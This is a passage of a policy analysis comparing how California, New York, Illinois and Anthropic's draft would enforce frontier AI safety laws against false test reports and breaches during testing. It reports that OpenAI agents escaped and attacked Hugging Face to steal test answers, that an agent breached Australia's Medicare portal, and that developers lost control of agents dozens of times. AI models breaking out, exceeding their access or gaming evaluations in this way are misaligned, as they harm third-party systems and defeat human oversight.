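The public evidence doesn't settle who was right about the wording. The Midas Project's complaint about timing is harder to answer, because OpenAI could have published its interpretation before the launch, when people could still object. A law could require courts to interpret an unclear promise as an ordinary reader would, unless the developer had published a narrower interpretation at least two weeks before release.

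Both versions of SB 1047 required frameworks to be specific, so the unclear wording might itself have been a breach, but only the July version would have let the state seek a fine for it.

The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny any investigation. The office has not since announced any action over the release.

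### A false report of the results

Suppose the officer makes the false claim in the document each law requires. Under SB 1047, that is the certification or statement of compliance, and under the three newer state laws, it is the public release report. Under Anthropic's draft, assume the officer makes the claim to the Commerce Department.

| Text | Who could expose the lie | Largest penalty for the company | Longest sentence for the officer |
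|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, July 2024 | An auditor within a year, or an employee at any time | $50 million | 4 years |
| SB 1047 as passed | The same | None, or $50 million if the failed test shows an imminent risk | Probably 3 years |
| SB 53 | An employee | $1 million | None for a report the company only publishes |
| RAISE Act as amended | An employee | $1 million | None for a report the company only publishes |
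| Illinois SB 315 | An auditor within about a year, or an employee | $1 million | None under the act |
| Anthropic's draft | An evaluator or an employee | None reported | 5 years, under existing federal law |

The state could sue or prosecute as soon as it had the evidence, but that evidence is hard to get because a false report looks complete. A reader can see that a promised test is missing, but not that a failed test was reported as passed. Only someone with the original test records can detect that, and neither California nor New York now gives any outsider regular access to them.

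Under the version of SB 1047 that passed, a company that ran a bioweapon test and hid a failed result could have faced a larger fine than a company that never ran the test. The attorney general could have used the failed test to prove an imminent risk, whereas a company that skipped the test would have had no such record. The other texts with fines avoid this problem by setting the same maximum for both companies.

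Without an auditor, the law depends on employees. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that SB 53 lets whistleblowers sue a developer that violates their rights and recover their legal costs. Illinois requires an anonymous reporting channel with monthly updates to the employee and quarterly summaries to the company's directors, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, though New York's general labor law would protect some employees.

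Where the officer tells the lie also matters more than it should, because the laws on false filings don't cover a report that the company only posts online. Requiring developers to also file their release reports with a public office would close most of that gap.

No public case matches these facts. The closest is California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which alleges that the company falsely assured the public that its tests took place under strict control and constant oversight. The suit concerns the company's general statements about safeguards, and nobody has shown that a particular officer lied about a particular result.

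### A break-in during testing

| Text | Who would learn of it, and how soon | What the state could do | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, July 2024 | Probably the Frontier Model Division, within 72 hours of the developer finding out | Sue for a fine; ask for a shutdown or deletion | $50 million |
| SB 1047 as passed | Probably the attorney general, within 72 hours of the developer finding out | Sue for a fine; get an injunction | $50 million |
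| SB 53 | The victim, but probably no state office | Sue for a fine if the developer broke its framework | $1 million |
| RAISE Act as amended | The same | The same | $1 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same, and perhaps an auditor within about a year | The same | $1 million |
| Anthropic's draft | Commerce Department, within 72 hours, if an evaluator finds an imminent catastrophic risk | Ask a federal court to block the model, if it can prove such a risk | None reported |

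In this case, the August amendments to SB 1047 would have done little to limit the state's enforcement. An hour of damage to somebody's server might have been enough for a fine if the attorney general could trace it to a broken duty, such as a failure to contain the model as promised in the framework.

Most of SB 1047's testing duties applied only before a developer used a model for something other than training or evaluation. The duties to follow the framework and report incidents had no such limit, so they would have covered a break-in during testing.

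The newer laws do worse on reporting because they define an incident more narrowly. SB 1047 covered events that "demonstrably" raised the risk of a critical harm, including autonomous behavior that no user had asked for and the failure of critical controls. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* lists the newer law's categories:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury
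- harm from a catastrophic risk that has actually come about
- loss of control that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

California and Illinois use much the same template. Short summaries can hide how narrow it is. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* lists "loss of control" as something California developers must report, but omits the requirement that someone be hurt. A model that breaks into a company and injures nobody falls outside the first three categories, and falls within the fourth only if it also deceived its developer in a sufficiently dangerous way.

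The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 tested this definition. Agents running on experimental OpenAI models got onto the public internet and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Mission Local reports that about 700 agents took part, essentially to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test that OpenAI had given them. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53.

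The public learned of the attack because OpenAI and outside investigators disclosed it. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* adds that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, and that none of them triggered the law. A law against catastrophic AI risk defines an incident too narrowly if it doesn't require a report when hundreds of agents attack another company.

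The Medicare breach matches the third case even more closely. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an OpenAI agent got into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, and the Australian government didn't learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable."

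A shorter deadline might not have helped. California's usual 15 days and New York's 72 hours both start when the developer learns of an incident, and OpenAI has said it learned of the Hugging Face attack only when Hugging Face told it. According to California's complaint, OpenAI and others have since identified further attacks, including some on foreign government databases of health information. A reporting deadline therefore has to come with a duty to monitor the model closely enough to notice a breakout.

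The state laws also would not have required OpenAI to tell Australia. They send reports to a state office or, when lives are in danger, to the police or another public safety agency. A better clause would require the developer to file a report whenever a model enters a computer system without the owner's permission, whatever the damage, and to tell the owner at the same time. This need not overwhelm the office. OpenAI told the attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and a small staff could read that many reports.

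### What California has done so far

By early December 2026, eleven months after SB 53 took effect, California had announced no fine and no lawsuit under the act's own penalty clause. The public steps around it are few:

- In February the attorney general's office declined to say whether it was investigating the release of GPT-5.3-Codex.
- In August the Office of Emergency Services told legislators that developers didn't have to report the Hugging Face attack.
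- By the end of September the attorney general, Rob Bonta, had opened a formal investigation of that attack and served a subpoena on OpenAI.
- On November 16 Bonta sued OpenAI, mainly over the attack.

In announcing the subpoena, the California Attorney General's office said it was also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California law (*Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). At about the same time, Bonta said his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026). There may also be confidential investigations under SB 53.

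The title page of the November complaint cites two general laws, the unfair competition law and a public nuisance statute from 1872, but not SB 53. A breach of SB 53 could still support the unfair competition claim, because that law covers business practices that other laws forbid. The complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. That failure would also violate SB 53 if the policies were part of OpenAI's published framework.

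Bonta can get more from the older laws than from SB 53. Under the nuisance claim, a court can order OpenAI to fix the danger. SB 53 has no general injunction clause. The unfair competition law caps penalties at $2,500 per violation, so 80 losses of control would come to at most $200,000 if each counted as one violation. But in *Jayhill*, a 1973 case about encyclopedia sellers, the California Supreme Court counted one violation for each customer deceived. If OpenAI misled 100,000 customers about its safeguards, the maximum would be $250 million.

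General laws also have a drawback. Bonta has to persuade a court that risky testing is a public nuisance, a theory that courts have barely considered for AI. Under SB 53 he would only have to show that the company didn't do something it promised in its framework.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). He said the company had worked constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to. The complaint calls the same exchanges stonewalling. It alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

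States without a frontier AI law have acted too. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in June, before the Hugging Face attack. In August, Alabama's attorney general announced a subpoena over the attack in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, a group of states contends that the incident showed a failure to test responsibly. So a state can investigate a well-publicized attack without a special statute. It is much less likely to learn of a skipped test that way, because a skipped test has no victim to complain.

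### How the three choices interact

The first case shows why the choices can't be judged one at a time. The expected fine for skipping the test is the fine multiplied by the chance that someone notices and by the chance that the state can prove its case, so raising one of these does little while another is close to zero. The next table starts from a law like SB 53 and changes it in steps. The percentages are invented, and the company gains $20 million by skipping the test.

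| Law | Chance that someone notices | Chance of proving the case | Fine | Expected fine | Does the company run the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like SB 53 | 20 percent | 90 percent | $1 million | $180,000 | No |
| With independent audits | 80 percent | 90 percent | $1 million | $720,000 | No |
| With a larger fine, but no audits | 20 percent | 90 percent | $50 million | $9 million | No |
| With both | 80 percent | 90 percent | $50 million | $36 million | Yes |
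| With both, but only after harm or imminent risk | 80 percent | 10 percent | $50 million | $4 million | No |

On these numbers, audits and larger fines work only in combination, and even the combination fails if the trigger is narrow. A legislature that tried audits alone, then replaced them with larger fines, could conclude that each had failed.

If the signed statement is honest and its reader understands it, the chance that someone notices the problem is close to 100 percent. A false statement can bring that chance close to zero, because it gives the office a reason to stop looking.

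Fines before harm also make lying more tempting. Under the July text of SB 1047, an officer who admitted that the company had skipped the test would have exposed it to a $50 million fine. Under the text that passed, the same admission would probably have led only to an order to run the test. The amendments therefore gave the company less reason to lie. They also made the state more dependent on honest statements, because without fines to deter the breach, the state had to find out about the missing test in time to stop the model or warn people. A legislature that removes fines before harm should therefore keep a penalty for false statements and apply it to the company as well as the officer. SB 1047 as passed imposed almost no such penalty on the company.

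Even an honest statement of compliance needs an expert reader. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, OpenAI openly explained why it hadn't applied the extra safeguards. Whether that explanation was good enough depends on whether its proxy tests could measure long-range autonomy, which is a question for engineers. A lawyer who received the same explanation in a statement of compliance might reasonably file it without questioning it. If companies expect that, they have little reason to worry about what they write, as long as it is true.

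An expert monitor without a remedy has the opposite problem. The Midas Project read the documents closely and found a serious question, but it could only publish what it found. Publicity has some effect. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began rewriting its safety rules and asked California for a tougher law. But most skipped tests won't make headlines around the world, as that attack did.
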